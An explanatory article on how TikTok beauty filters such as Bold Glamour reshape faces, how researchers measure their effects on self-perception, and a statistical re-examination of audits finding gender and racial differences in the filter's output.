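# Beauty filters on TikTok: how they change faces, what they do to self-perception, and how they are tested for bias

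## How a face filter works and how its effects are measured

A beauty filter is a camera effect that brings a face closer to an idea of attractiveness by smoothing the skin, adding make-up or reshaping the features. It is one kind of augmented reality (AR) effect, a computer-made change laid over live camera video. Other AR effects add dog ears or virtual sunglasses. On TikTok, the short-video app, people pick an effect, see it on their face on the phone's screen, and post the altered video.

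MIT Technology Review's *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves* traces the practice back to *purikura*, the photo booths in Japanese arcades of the mid-1990s where customers decorated their own portraits. Live face effects reached a mass audience in 2015, after the messaging app Snapchat bought the Ukrainian company Looksery and released its "Lenses". Platforms then began letting outsiders make effects. Facebook's *Introducing Camera Effects Platform* (2017) announced a face tracker that selected developers could use without programming, and Snapchat let outside creators build face filters from April 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Snapchat's Newest Feature Lets You Build Your Own Face Filter*). TikTok opened Effect House, its tool for making effects, to everyone in April 2022. By then, some 450 creators in the trial phase had supplied effects for more than 1.5 billion videos,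 according to TikTok's *Taking community-inspired creativity to the next level with Effect House* (2022). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended outside creators' effects in January 2025.

### Moving points on a face

Platforms keep their filters' code closed, but Google engineers have published a pipeline of the older kind in enough detail to follow. *Real-time Facial Surface Geometry from Monocular Video on Mobile GPUs* (Kartynnik, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2019) describes a small neural network that scans the camera frame and returns a rectangle around the face, with the approximate positions of a few points such as the eye centres and the tip of the nose. The software rotates the rectangle until the eyes are level, crops it and shrinks it to 256 by 256 pixels.

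A second network then places the facial landmarks, which are numbered points on the eyes, nose, lips and outline of the face. Earlier work typically used 68 landmarks. Google's network places 468 and joins them into a fixed net, called the mesh, with the points packed most densely where faces vary most and where viewers are most sensitive to error. Each point has x and y coordinates for its position in the image and a z coordinate for its depth. The network estimates depth without a sensor, after training on synthetic faces, so the depth values are accurate enough for placing virtual glasses on a face but not for much more. Other companies track different numbers of landmarks (Snapchat's tool tracks 93), but the 468-point mesh is still in use, for example in *FaceCam* (2026), a paper on moving the virtual camera in portrait video.

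The points land close to where a person would put them. The average error was about 4% of the distance between the eyes, while trained human annotators marking the same photograph differed from one another by about 2.6%. Even that can be too coarse for make-up, because lipstick a few pixels off the lip looks wrong at once. *Attention Mesh* (Grishchenko, Ablavatski and colleagues, 2020) therefore added separate sub-networks for the lips and eyes. The researchers showed 80 people ten images and asked whether the lipstick was real. The viewers mistook 46% of the virtual samples for real and 38% of the real ones for virtual, which is slightly better than guessing.

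Reshaping comes next. Snap's *Face Stretch*, the manual page for a tool in Snapchat's effect-making software, shows how a creator does it: by dragging points on a model face, symmetrically unless they choose otherwise, and setting the strength with a slider. The arithmetic underneath is simple. Take an invented face that looks straight at the camera, with the midline of the nose at x = 500 pixels and its edges at 470 and 530, so that the nose is 60 pixels wide. To narrow it by 15%, the software multiplies each edge's distance from the midline by 0.85:

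x′ = 500 + 0.85 × (x − 500)

The edges move to 474.5 and 525.5, which makes the nose 51 pixels wide. Their y values don't change. If the nearest cheek points, at 400 and 600, also stay fixed, the 70 pixels of cheek on each side stretch to 74.5. When the head tilts, the software has to move the points across the face rather than across the screen, which is one reason it needs the whole mesh and not just two points on the nose.

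*Beauty Filters* (Opitz, 2020) explains that skin smoothing is essentially blurring. Suppose a blemish one pixel wide has a brightness of 120 and the skin around it has a brightness of 180. Replacing the blemish with the average of the three-by-three block around it raises its brightness to about 173, and few people would notice the remaining difference. Blurring makes pores and fine lines disappear in the same way. The software uses the landmarks to locate the eyes, brows and lips, which must stay sharp. It adds make-up by attaching a flat image to the mesh, so the make-up bends when the wearer smiles. A light blush might mix 30% of the make-up colour with 70% of the skin colour beneath, so that the skin's own shading shows through.

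The filter must repeat all these steps for every frame, so at 30 frames a second it has about 33 milliseconds each time. Kartynnik and colleagues' system took 2.5 milliseconds to place the mesh on an iPhone XS and 7.4 on a Pixel 3. It saves time by starting from the face's position in the previous frame and running the detector again only if the face seems lost. It also reduces slight jitter in the points between frames, smoothing them strongly when the face is still and lightly when it moves fast.

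### Redrawing the face

In a generative filter, a neural network takes in a picture of the face and produces a new one. The best-known way to train such a network is as half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Spyscape's *Your Own Personal Deepfake* explains that a GAN has a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which sorts images into real and generated. The discriminator outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to maximize log D(real) + log(1 − D(generated)) and adjusting the generator to raise D(generated). Early on, the generated images might score 0.05. As they improve, the discriminator has to find subtler faults, and in the ideal case it ends up unable to tell the two kinds apart and outputs 0.5 for every image. For a filter, the "real" images are faces with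 the desired look, and training needs an extra penalty for straying from the person in the input, because otherwise the generator could produce any face with that look.

The clearest account of how this runs on a phone comes from YouTube, whose engineers described their own effects in *From massive models to mobile magic* (Vakunov and Svystun, 2025). They start with a large generative model, at first a GAN called StyleGAN2 and later Google DeepMind's image generator Imagen. The large model is far too slow for live video, so they use it to produce thousands of before-and-after pairs and train a much smaller network to imitate the change. The small network takes about 6 milliseconds per frame on a Pixel 8 Pro. The software still uses the mesh to find the face and line up the crop, then fits the redrawn crop back into the frame.

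Because the network redraws the whole picture, a carelessly built filter can change a person's skin tone or glasses when it was only supposed to add a smile. To prevent this, the YouTube team tunes the large model to each face before editing it. Outside testers who see lighter skin in the output cannot tell from the picture alone whether the change was intended or is a reconstruction error.

Mesh filters and generative filters behave differently when a hand passes in front of the face. The filter maker Luke Hurd, in PetaPixel's *Hyper-Realistic AI Face Filter Shocks TikTok Users* (2023), explained that a traditional filter lays a mesh over the face and loses its place when a hand gets in between, though Google's mesh network could complete a face that was slightly covered. The mesh doesn't include fingers, so unless the software separately cuts the hand out, blush is drawn over it. A generative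 network processes the pixels of the image it is given, including those of the hand. YouTube's engineers also pasted synthetic hands over faces in their training pairs, so the small network had many examples of what the result should look like.

TikTok's Bold Glamour filter attracted interest when it appeared in 2023 because it stayed realistic with a hand over half the face, as Meyer (2023) noted in *'Psychological warfare'*. Gizmodo reported that TikTok had made the filter itself, "allegedly" with a GAN. It is reasonable to infer a GAN from how the filter behaves, but the hand test shows only that the filter copes with obstruction, which several designs could do.

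### Retouching and effects on TikTok

TikTok can alter a user's face even when they haven't picked an effect. The app has its own retouching, separate from the effects menu, which MIT Technology Review found under a setting called "Enhance". In 2021 a user named Tori Dawn noticed that their jaw looked different in the app with no filter on. It returned to normal when they covered most of their face with a hand, as would be expected if a landmark filter could no longer detect the face. TikTok fixed the fault without explaining it, according to Inverse's *TikTok was altering people's faces without asking*. In 2023 another user found retouching switched on in her default settings and turned it off, as PetaPixel reported in *TikToker Notices Something Strange About Her Face in the App's Camera*. Daily Dot has since described a test version that has controls for eye size and face shape but doesn't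 tell viewers when they have been used.

Effects are easier to trace than built-in retouching because each has a name, so a researcher can look one up and count the videos that use it. Effects from outside creators, which TikTok reviews before release, also carry the maker's username. TikTok makes other effects itself, including Bold Glamour. Built-in retouching can't be looked up this way, and it can also spoil a comparison, because if it is on while someone records the "unfiltered" face, the baseline is already filtered.

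### Measuring what a filter does to faces

Some studies of beauty filters examine how they change images of faces, and others examine how they affect people. To study the images, researchers use audits, which test a system from outside by feeding it chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. The main obstacle is access, because most filters run only on live video from a phone. In *OpenFilter*, Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) reject collecting people's selfies from the platforms as unethical. They instead run the app on a simulated Android phone and feed it stored photographs through a virtual webcam, while a script turns on the filter and saves the result. This method processes an image every four seconds, or around 22,000 a day. To test TikTok, Doh, in a doctoral thesis, played videos of faces on a screen in front of a real phone.

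Either way, the researcher has two versions of the same face and can make a paired comparison. If f is a measurement before the filter and f* is the same measurement after it, the effect is f* − f. For the invented nose above, that is 51 − 60 = −9 pixels. Each person is compared only with themselves, so differences between people cancel out. To test whether the effect differs between groups, the researcher also needs to know the gender and race of the people in the photographs. Doh used a set in which people had reported these themselves, so software didn't have to guess.

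"Algorithmic bias" can mean several things, including that a filter works less reliably for some groups than for others. Opitz wrote in 2020 that filters were more likely to malfunction on Black people and people of colour. A filter that treats men and women differently can also fail by mistaking one for the other. An overall average hides such differences. Kartynnik and colleagues, for example, give a single landmark error of 4% for 1,700 images from around the world, but the error for one group could be twice as high. Testing for this kind of bias therefore requires a separate error rate for each group.

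A filter can also work as intended on everyone and still change some faces more than others. Suppose it sets every nose to 51 pixels instead of shrinking each one by 15%, as in the earlier example. A 60-pixel nose loses nine pixels and a 54-pixel nose loses three. The filter changes people more when their features start further from the target, and they also end up looking more like everyone else.

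Critics' main charge is that filters impose one standard of beauty on everyone. A research question in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* (2022) is whether beauty filters encode a white canon of beauty. Riccio (2025) considers the shape of the nose and eyes, the lips and the type of hair as well as skin tone, and distinguishes colourism, the preference for lighter skin within a racial or ethnic group, from racism between groups. In this sense, a filter could be Eurocentric without changing skin tone. *Filters of Identity* (Doh, Canali and Oliver, 2025) finds both misclassification and enforced conformity in Bold Glamour, and the two problems need different remedies. Training on photographs balanced across ages, genders and skin tones, such as those the YouTube team gathered, should make a filter's errors more even across groups. However, it does not change the look the filter is designed to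 produce, and may only make the filter apply that look more reliably to everyone.

### Measuring what a filter does to people

Researchers use experiments or surveys to find out whether a filter makes people unhappy, because measuring pixels can't show this. In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees a filter, ideally at random, so that any later difference between the groups can be attributed to the filter. In 2019, Amy Niu, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, photographed 325 college-aged women, filtered some of the pictures without telling the women, and asked how they felt about the results. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* (2021) reports her then-unpublished findings that Chinese women felt better about themselves with the edited pictures, while the editing made little difference to American women. Experiments like this can isolate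 a cause, but usually only for effects that appear within minutes.

Surveys can measure everyday filter use, but they lack the control of an experiment. Rosalind Gill's 2021 survey of 175 young women in the UK, which Doh summarises, found that 48% used beauty filters at least weekly and that nearly 80% thought social media harmed the way they saw themselves. The second figure covers social media as a whole, not just filters. Even if filter users were unhappier, the reason may be that women who already dislike their looks use filters more often.

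Both designs depend on questionnaires. Body dissatisfaction, a negative judgement of one's own appearance, is the most straightforward to ask about. People rate how satisfied they are with their face or body, and can do so again right after using a filter. Self-objectification means seeing oneself mainly as an object that others look at. The psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts argued in 1997 that women in particular come to see themselves as an observer would and begin to monitor themselves. One common questionnaire asks people to rank bodily attributes by importance, and those who put looks above strength or health score higher. Someone can be content with their appearance and still score high, so the two measures need not rise or fall together.

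Self-discrepancy is the gap a person perceives between how they look and how they would like to look. Someone who rates their present looks at 5 out of 10 and their ideal at 7 has a gap of 2. If the gap is 3 after ten minutes with a filter, the filter may have lowered their rating of their present looks to 4 or raised their ideal to 8. Researchers can tell which change occurred only if they record both ratings.

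## Bold Glamour: what TikTok's best-known filter changes in a face

TikTok "quietly released" Bold Glamour in February 2023 (The Star, *Warnings over AI and toxic beauty myths dog TikTok’s Bold Glamour filter*, 2023), and within days users were filming their reactions to it. The Verge's *Why won’t TikTok confirm the Bold Glamour filter is AI?* describes a typical video, in which a woman touched her lips, eyelids and cheeks as if she doubted they were hers. Some users said they felt worse about their looks after turning the filter off.

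By 1 March, people had made 5.9 million videos with the filter, according to PetaPixel, and The Verge soon afterwards put the number at more than 9 million. By 10 March, these videos had more than 400 million views, Allyn reported in *Does the ‘Bold Glamour’ filter push unrealistic beauty standards?* (2023). That is an average of roughly 45 views per video, or fewer if the number of videos had kept growing, so most of them must have had small audiences. Dazed later reported 46.8 million videos, and by 2025 the total was around 250 million.

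Other TikTok beauty filters have been used in more posts than Bold Glamour. One that adds freckles and eyelashes had reached 391 million posts and one named "Light make up" 286 million, though neither is nearly as famous. A video count also doesn't measure approval. Griffin (2023) points out in *TikTok’s Confidence-Destroying Bold Glamour Filter is the Logical Product of Platforms Built* that users who performed horror at the filter were joining the trend as much as those who marvelled at it.

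The look was familiar. The Verge described sharp contouring (shading that makes the face look more sculpted) along the sides of the face and nose, a matte complexion, thicker brows and plumper lips. Griffin thought the filter drew attention more for its realism than its style. When users tugged at their cheeks or wiped a hand across their faces, the filter stayed in place. It also changed faces less than many earlier filters did. Luke Hurd, the filter maker, told The Verge that it was "just subtle enough to still be you".

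### The evidence about the technology

TikTok had not revealed how Bold Glamour works by November 2025. In March 2023 it ignored several emails from The Verge asking whether the filter used AI, and it declined to discuss the design with Allyn. A spokesperson instead sent a statement saying that TikTok encourages creators to be true to themselves and labels videos made with such filters. Outsiders have therefore had to infer how the filter works from how it behaves and from what else TikTok was releasing at the time.

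Hurd inferred that Bold Glamour uses a GAN. Unlike a mesh filter, he said in Gizmodo's *TikTok's 'Bold Glamour' and 'Teenage Look' Filters Are Terrifying Its Audience*, it "takes the camera image itself and then processes it". The filter stays stable when a hand passes in front of the face, which fits this account, but a mesh filter with a second network to mask out the hand could be just as stable.

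The filter was also less stable than its reputation suggested. The Verge wrote that it "barely" distorts, and Memo Akten, who teaches computational art at the University of California, San Diego, said that it "often (not always)" looks believable. Studying its failures might help to identify its design, since a mesh filter would tend to paint make-up on fingers held in front of the face, while a generative one would be more likely to smear them.

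Akten seems to have had a different mechanism in mind from Hurd. In a 27 February post, reproduced in The Decoder's *TikTok's latest beauty filter is almost indistinguishable from reality*, he called the changes to facial structure "trivial once it builds the face 3d mesh". Both could be right, because a filter can use a mesh to align the face before a network redraws it, as YouTube's effects do.

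The timing also hints that Bold Glamour is a generative effect. On 22 February, days before the filter took off, TikTok added generative face effects to Effect House. The effects, listed in Filtermaker's *The new types of TikTok filters*, erase the eyebrows, add a smile or pucker the lips. TikTok's guides for creators promised that they would match the user's skin and look seamless. So TikTok could run generative face effects on phones that same month. But each effect changes a single feature, and creators could not use the two mouth effects together, so nobody could have built Bold Glamour from these effects alone. TikTok made the filter in-house, though, and was not limited to the tools it gave creators.

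A GAN's two networks compete only during training, and the training images determine the look that the generator learns to produce. Once the filter is on a phone, the generator can work alone, applying what it learned without looking up any of those images. Allyn's explanation that a GAN compares the user's face with "a database of endless other faces", which other press reports repeat, therefore needs some correction.

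Bold Glamour most likely uses a generative network of some kind, but the case that it is a GAN is weaker. TikTok may have trained a small network to imitate a large model of another kind, as YouTube did, and users could not have told the difference from the output. Petr Somol, the AI research director at the security firm Gen, says in The Express Tribune's *Warnings over AI and toxic beauty myths dog TikTok's Bold Glamour filter* that such filters had existed for a couple of years and that TikTok's was "pretty fine-tuned and well done". Akten also credited the engineering that made it run reliably on a phone.

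### Ten faces with and without the filter

Researchers can measure the filter's effects without knowing how it works. John Toms and four colleagues did so in a 2025 paper in the journal *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open*, which Petrova (2025) describes in *Researchers have decoded TikTok’s viral Bold Glamour filter*. For each of ten women, they compared one unfiltered smartphone picture with one filtered picture. Software mapped nearly a thousand points on each face, and the researchers judged skin texture and make-up by eye. Many of the changes to facial structure were smaller than 10%, but the lips changed much more.

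| Part of the face | Change with the filter | Procedures with a similar aim |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | Upper lip 25% taller on average, lower lip 16% | Lip lift |
| Nose | Narrower tip and base, tip turned further up | Rhinoplasty (nose surgery) |
| Eyebrows | Right brow slightly higher; brows thicker and darker | Brow lift, microblading (fine tattooed strokes) |
| Cheekbones | More defined | None named |
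| Jaw and forehead | Wider jawline, taller forehead | None named |
| Skin | Fewer wrinkles, smile lines and hollows under the eyes; dark patches gone | Chemical peel, laser resurfacing |

The percentages make the change to the lips sound bigger than it looks, because lips are small. If a woman's upper lip is 8 millimetres tall and her lower lip 10, the average changes make them 10 and 11.6 millimetres. The upper lip gains 2 millimetres, about as much as a 34-millimetre-wide nose loses if the filter narrows it by 6%.

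The wider jaw is surprising, since Allyn described "skinnier" faces and Gizmodo's reporter thought the filter had removed the fat from her partner's cheeks. Contouring may explain the difference, because dark shading below the cheekbones makes the cheeks look hollow even if the outline of the face has grown.

The filter's shading also complicates the measurements, because the software has to use an image with altered light and shade to estimate how far a cheekbone projects or the tip of a nose turns up. If the filter darkens the sides of a nose, the software might even place the edges closer together than they are.

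Changes in the phone's distance from the face could also distort the measurements. Bold Glamour works on live video, so the two pictures of each woman were presumably separate shots. If she held the phone 40 centimetres away for the first and 38 for the second, everything in the second picture would be about 5% larger. Dividing each measurement by the distance between the eyes would remove most of this error, provided the filter leaves the eyes where they are. Without this correction, the general enlargement of the face is the least reliable finding. The narrower nose is more reliable, because a closer camera would have made the nose look wider. The change in the upper lip is too large for a small shift in distance to explain, although pursing or relaxing the mouth between shots would affect it.

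Small changes are also hard to detect in a sample of ten women. If the increase in upper-lip height varied between the women with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval around the average of 25% would run from about 18% to 32%, so the filter would clearly be enlarging the lip. With the same spread, a 5% change in another feature would have an interval from about −2% to 12%, which includes zero. Testing many features also produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, about two out of 40 unchanged features would be expected to look changed by chance. The slight lift of the right eyebrow, with no matching lift reported on the left, could be one of these false positives.

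A sample of ten women also cannot show what the filter does to men, whom it treats differently, or whether the changes vary with race. Akten, one man judging his own face by eye, saw a wider forehead, a narrower nose, fuller lips and a stronger chin, all broadly in line with the measurements, but also lower eyebrows.

### The filter and the surgeon

The procedures in the table share the filter's aims but may not produce the same face. A lip lift removes a strip of skin between the nose and the mouth so that more of the red upper lip shows. It doesn't enlarge the lower lip, which usually needs injected filler, while the filter enlarges both lips at once. Akten's list includes a "shorter" upper lip, which is odd for a face with fuller lips. If he meant the skin above the mouth, he was describing the visible result of a lip lift.

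In rhinoplasty, a surgeon reshapes bone and cartilage, and the new nose has to look right from every side and in any light. A filter only has to produce a convincing picture from the camera's position, and it can do this partly with shading. Filters and cosmetic procedures probably differ most in what they do to skin. Peels and lasers remove outer layers so that smoother skin grows back, but the new skin still has pores, unlike the "pore-less" face that Allyn describes a user in Toronto seeing on her screen.

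Toms and colleagues suggest that surgeons could use such filters in consultations to help patients show what they want, but warn that the images may set a standard that surgery cannot reach. Both points seem right. A filtered picture helps the patient and surgeon agree on a direction, such as a narrower nose tip, but is a poor guide to how much of the change the surgeon can deliver.

### Why viewers miss the changes

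Toms and colleagues could compare each woman's filtered face with her unfiltered one. A stranger scrolling through TikTok sees only the filtered version and can compare it only with other faces, which vary considerably. Suppose women's noses average 34 millimetres across, with a standard deviation of 3. A nose that the filter narrowed from 34 to 32 millimetres would still be ordinary, so a stranger couldn't tell that it used to be wider. Someone who knows the woman well is more likely to notice because they remember her face.

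A phone's small screen helps to hide the changes. If it shows the face at about a third of its real size, those two millimetres shrink to less than one, and the face is usually talking or moving. Viewers can attribute much of the rest to make-up, since people do contour their noses and draw outside their lips. The name "Bold Glamour" encourages this because it suggests cosmetics rather than a reshaped jaw. Doh and colleagues also argue that the names of TikTok's beauty filters promote an ideal while obscuring how much the face has changed.

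Viewers may also have little reason to question changes they like. *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness* reports an experiment in which people rated women's faces as more attractive when the lips were enlarged. Lip enlargement is also the largest change in the Toms measurements.

With older filters, the make-up could slip when a hand crossed the face, and even an unsuspecting viewer might have noticed. Bold Glamour mostly removes that clue. People were already not very good at spotting altered images. In a 2017 study cited by The Verge, they recognised manipulation only about 60 to 70% of the time. The study predates Bold Glamour by six years, so it doesn't measure how often people detect this filter.

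Repeated exposure could make filters even harder to detect. *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics* notes that earlier experiments, mostly on natural properties such as brightness and complexion, generally found large adaptation effects, in which looking at altered faces shifts people's sense of what a normal face looks like. If the same happens with reshaped features, filtered faces would gradually stop looking odd to someone who sees them every day.

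The remaining sign of a filter is the label TikTok puts on the video, which works only if people look for it. Even Hurd, who has made filters for Instagram and Snapchat, told Allyn that he often had to check the corner of the screen to see whether someone was using a filter, and that lately they had been.

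## The Bold Glamour audit: different changes by gender and race

Toms and colleagues measured only women, and too few to compare races. In *What TikTok Claims, what Bold Glamour Does*, Doh, Canali and Oliver (2025) tested the filter on 208 photographs of women and men from four racial groups. They concluded that it reinforces Eurocentric beauty standards and that its effects don't match TikTok's claims to be inclusive. Their figures strongly support their claim that Bold Glamour changes women and men differently. The evidence on race is more mixed, and some of it seems to point away from a white ideal.

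### Showing photographs to a phone

The photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose portraits have the same pose, similar clothing and a plain background. Doh and colleagues used people's self-reported gender and race to choose 26 portraits for each of eight groups: Asian, Black, Latino and white women and men.

TikTok doesn't accept uploaded test images, so the researchers turned the portraits into one-minute videos and played them in front of a phone mounted on a ring light, a circular lamp used for filming. The phone recorded each face without a filter and then with Bold Glamour. This produced 16 videos, which would fit one unfiltered and one filtered recording for each group. If so, each face was on screen for a little over two seconds. The approach drew on *Facial Biometrics in the Social Media Era*, by Mirabet-Herranz, Galdi and Dugelay, which tested how popular filters from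 three platforms affect face recognition and other kinds of face analysis.

Using a photograph avoids the main weakness of comparing two selfies, which is that the person may smile, purse their lips or lean towards the camera between recordings. Because the photograph is flat, a slight movement of the phone shifts, turns or skews the whole picture together, and software can reverse that.

Light from the lamp can also reflect off the screen and wash out the picture, which removes more detail from dark skin than from light skin. Two neighbouring patches of light skin with brightnesses of 200 and 180 differ by 10%. If the reflection adds 10 to both, the difference falls to 9.5%. For patches of dark skin at 50 and 45, which also differ by 10%, it falls to 8.3%. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered recordings doesn't remove the problem, even though both contain the same reflection, because the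 filter may respond differently to a washed-out face. Some of the racial differences in the audit could therefore come from the set-up. Filming a few dozen people in person would be a good check.

### The Disclaimer Block

Doh and colleagues measured the changes with a procedure they call the Disclaimer Block. The idea comes from *Deconstructing AR Beauty Filters to Unbiased Body Image* (2024), which proposed a "disclaimer" feature that would show users which parts of their face a filter had changed, and by how much. An early version averaged many video frames, which reduced noise but also blurred the finer changes. For the audit, the researchers instead compared a single clear frame of each face before and after filtering.

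The software first aligns the two frames. It finds distinctive spots that appear in both, such as the corner of an eye or a fold in a collar, and calculates the shift, rotation and change of perspective that best match them up. If the lips have a brightness of 110 and the skin next to them 180, an alignment error of even one pixel creates a false change of 70 along the edge of the mouth.

The software then blurs both frames slightly to reduce noise and subtracts one from the other, pixel by pixel, to map where the filter changed the image. The researchers divided the face into 30 regions, using the 468-point mesh described by Google's engineers, so that they could compare the filter's effect on different areas, such as two parts of the cheek.

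A map of pixel differences shows where a face has changed but not what kind of change it was. A patch of skin beside the mouth darkens by the same amount whether the filter has enlarged the lip or painted lipstick outside it. To measure shape, the researchers used FaceGen, a program that builds a 3D model of a face from a picture. FaceGen uses a statistical summary of 273 scanned heads to describe each face as a list of numbers. One number places the lips on a scale from "deflated" to "inflated", and others describe the eyes, cheekbones, cheeks, chin, jaw and nose. The audit used 13 such scales.

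Someone has to operate FaceGen by hand for every picture. Doh and colleagues therefore blended the 26 faces in each group into an average face, once without the filter and once with it, which left 16 pictures to process in place of 416. The change on each scale i is again the filtered score minus the unfiltered one:

dᵢ = f*ᵢ − fᵢ

The average white woman's lips, for instance, went from −0.22 to +0.91 on FaceGen's own scale, a change of 1.13 points. These points don't convert directly into millimetres or percentages.

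The audit's averages can show that a group's lips grew, but not whether the people in that group came to look more alike. For example, if a filter changed three noses of 51, 60 and 69 pixels to 60 pixels each, the noses would become identical but their average would stay the same.

### Are the filtered faces lighter?

For brightness, the researchers could use all the individual faces. They described each pixel's colour by its hue, its saturation and its "value", which is simply the highest of its red, green and blue levels. Writing V for the value before the filter and V* for the value after it, the change for one face is the average over its pixels:

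ΔB = mean(V* − V)

A positive result means a lighter picture. Doh and colleagues then tested each group with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether increases or decreases dominate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the filter had no overall tendency to lighten or darken faces.

| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | No significant change | Darker (p = 0.0000007) |
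| Black | Lighter (p = 0.030) | Darker (p = 0.00006) |
| Latino | No significant change | Darker (p = 0.00001) |
| White | Lighter (p = 0.052) | Darker (p = 0.007) |

The filter clearly darkens men in all four groups, but whether it lightens women is much less certain. Doh and colleagues count the result for white women as significant, but its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so only the result for Black women meets that threshold. Even that result is fragile because the researchers ran eight tests. Holm's method, a common correction for multiple tests, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by eight, the next with 0.05 divided by seven, and so on. After this correction, the results remain significant for all four groups of men but for none of the groups of women.

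The difference between the sexes is still well supported. The researchers pooled the groups and compared all the women with all the men, using two tests that both gave p-values far below one in a million. One of them, the Mann–Whitney test, compares every man with every woman, and the woman had the higher ΔB in roughly four pairs out of five. But the filter would produce this pattern even if it darkened men's faces and left women's unchanged. The pooled tests therefore don't support the audit's further conclusion that Bold Glamour lightens women's faces across all races.

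The women's average change was also only about an eighth the size of the men's (+0.000000482 against −0.00000388). Both numbers are strangely small. Digital pictures usually store brightness in 256 steps, so if the audit's scale runs from 0 to 1, men's faces darkened by about a thousandth of one step, which nobody could see. It seems more likely that the calculation included some further scaling, such as dividing twice by the number of pixels. The published averages show the direction of the change and the ratio between women and men, but not whether a viewer would notice anything.

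The women's shift is so small that the recording process could also explain it. If each group had its own pair of videos, a slight change in the phone's exposure between the two would have lightened or darkened all 26 faces together, which would have looked like an effect of the filter in the test. This explanation is less likely for the men, because the exposure would have had to change in the same direction four times. Recording each group several times, or mixing the groups within each video, would show whether exposure caused the shift.

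The brightness score is affected by more than skin tone. Bold Glamour thickens and darkens the eyebrows of both sexes, and it gives men a vertical shadow down the face. Both changes lower a man's average brightness without making his skin darker in the ordinary sense. In women, erasing the dark patches under the eyes would raise the average slightly. Similarly, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that AI image generators gave women darker skin than men on several standard scales, and suggests that blush, contouring and warm-toned make-up in the pictures had shifted the measurements. For a filter that applies make-up, a better measure of skin tone would use a patch of plain skin, as far as possible from the brows and the contouring.

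### A feminine and a masculine version

Some TikTok users already suspected that Bold Glamour predicts their gender. The audit found two styles of output. In the feminine style, the filter puts make-up on the eyelids, enlarges the lips and adds blush diagonally along the cheekbones. In the masculine style, it leaves out the eye make-up and adds shading down the face, which makes the jaw look squarer.

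The filter also changed the shape of women's faces about 30% more than men's. The average change across the 13 scales, ignoring direction, was 0.491 for women and 0.379 for men. Lips grew by 0.818 in women and 0.613 in men. The largest single change reported was to women's cheeks, at −1.005, although Doh and colleagues call the lips the most transformed feature across both genders, which may be true when women and men are taken together.

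The researchers interpret the changes as softness for women and angularity for men, but the jaw figures don't fit this very well. Women's jaws moved by −0.810 and men's moved in the same direction by about half as much, −0.435. Yet the researchers describe the women's jaws as softened and the men's as enhanced. The contrast people see in the pictures may come more from the shading than from the shape.

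Shading could also have affected the scores, as it could in the measurements by Toms and colleagues. The filter puts more make-up on women, which might explain much of the gap between the sexes. Over 13 scales, the women's changes add up to about 6.4 and the men's to about 4.9. If the change of 1.0 in women's cheeks came entirely from make-up, and men's cheeks had not changed, it would account for about two-thirds of the difference. The audit also gives no margin of error for the two averages, each based on only four blended faces.

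The two styles are still visible in the pictures, but it is less clear how the filter chooses between them. It might use a separate gender classifier, a program that labels each face male or female, and apply one of two sets of changes. Or it could be a single generative network that learned from examples to add lipstick to faces with certain features, without labelling them by gender. In the audit, Doh and colleagues write that they cannot claim to have demonstrated explicit gender classification. *Filters of Identity*, also by Doh and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that Bold Glamour applies its changes "based on algorithmically inferred gender".

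Researchers could help distinguish the two designs by gradually blending a man's face into a woman's and applying the filter at each stage. A filter that uses a classifier to choose between two sets of changes would probably switch abruptly somewhere in the middle, whereas a single network might produce a mixture of the two styles along the way. Doh and colleagues could sort the outputs into two types, which is some evidence for a switch, though people looking for two categories may overlook faces in between.

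### When a woman gets the masculine version

In 14 of the 208 cases, the filter gave a woman the changes it usually gives men, or the reverse. Of the 13 women affected, eight were Black, three were white and two were Latina. No Asian women were affected, and the only man was white.

Doh and colleagues conclude that the mismatches disproportionately affect women, especially Black women. They report the counts without a significance test, but Fisher's exact test is easy to apply and suits counts this small.

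Among the 52 Black and white women compared, there were 11 mismatches. If race made no difference, any 11 of the 52 would have been equally likely to be affected. At least eight of the 11 would then be Black in 8.6% of cases, and at least eight would be white in another 8.6%, for a combined p-value of about 0.17. This means a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

| Comparison | Mismatched outputs | p |
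|---|---|---|
| All women and all men | 13 of 104 and 1 of 104 | 0.001 |
| Black women and all other women | 8 of 26 and 5 of 78 | 0.003 |
| Black women and Asian women | 8 of 26 and 0 of 26 | 0.004 |
| Black women and Latina women | 8 of 26 and 2 of 26 | 0.08 |
| Black women and white women | 8 of 26 and 3 of 26 | 0.17 |

The comparison between Black women and all the others is much stronger because its second group has three times as many women. However, it singles out Black women after the counts are known, and any of the four groups could have come out worst. Multiplying the p-value by four roughly corrects for this and gives about 0.012, which is still below 0.05. So the audit provides fairly good evidence that Black women are more likely than other women to get the masculine version. It doesn't establish a gap between Black and white women specifically, even though 31% against 12% looks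 large.

The rates are also imprecise. For Black women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 50%, and for white women from about 4% to 29%. If the true rates were 31% and 12%, a study would need around 70 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing each face to the filter more than once would also help, because a face near the boundary between the two styles might not get the same one every time, and a single frame can't reveal this.

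The Weizenbaum Institute's *Analyzing Digital Aesthetics*, an article based on an interview with Canali, describes these errors as cases where the filter failed to detect a face accurately or altered it in ways that don't reflect the person's real appearance. The researchers counted only faces that received the other gender's style, so the 31% is not a rate of failed face detection.

The pattern would not be surprising if Bold Glamour does use a gender classifier. Doh, Oliver and two other researchers tested three such classifiers on computer-generated faces in *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (2025). One of them, InsightFace, correctly identified the gender of 94.6% of the women the image generator had been told to make attractive. Its accuracy on women varied with the trait requested, while its accuracy on men stayed at around 85%. A beauty filter that relied on a classifier like this might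 be most likely to misclassify the women who looked least like the filter's ideal.

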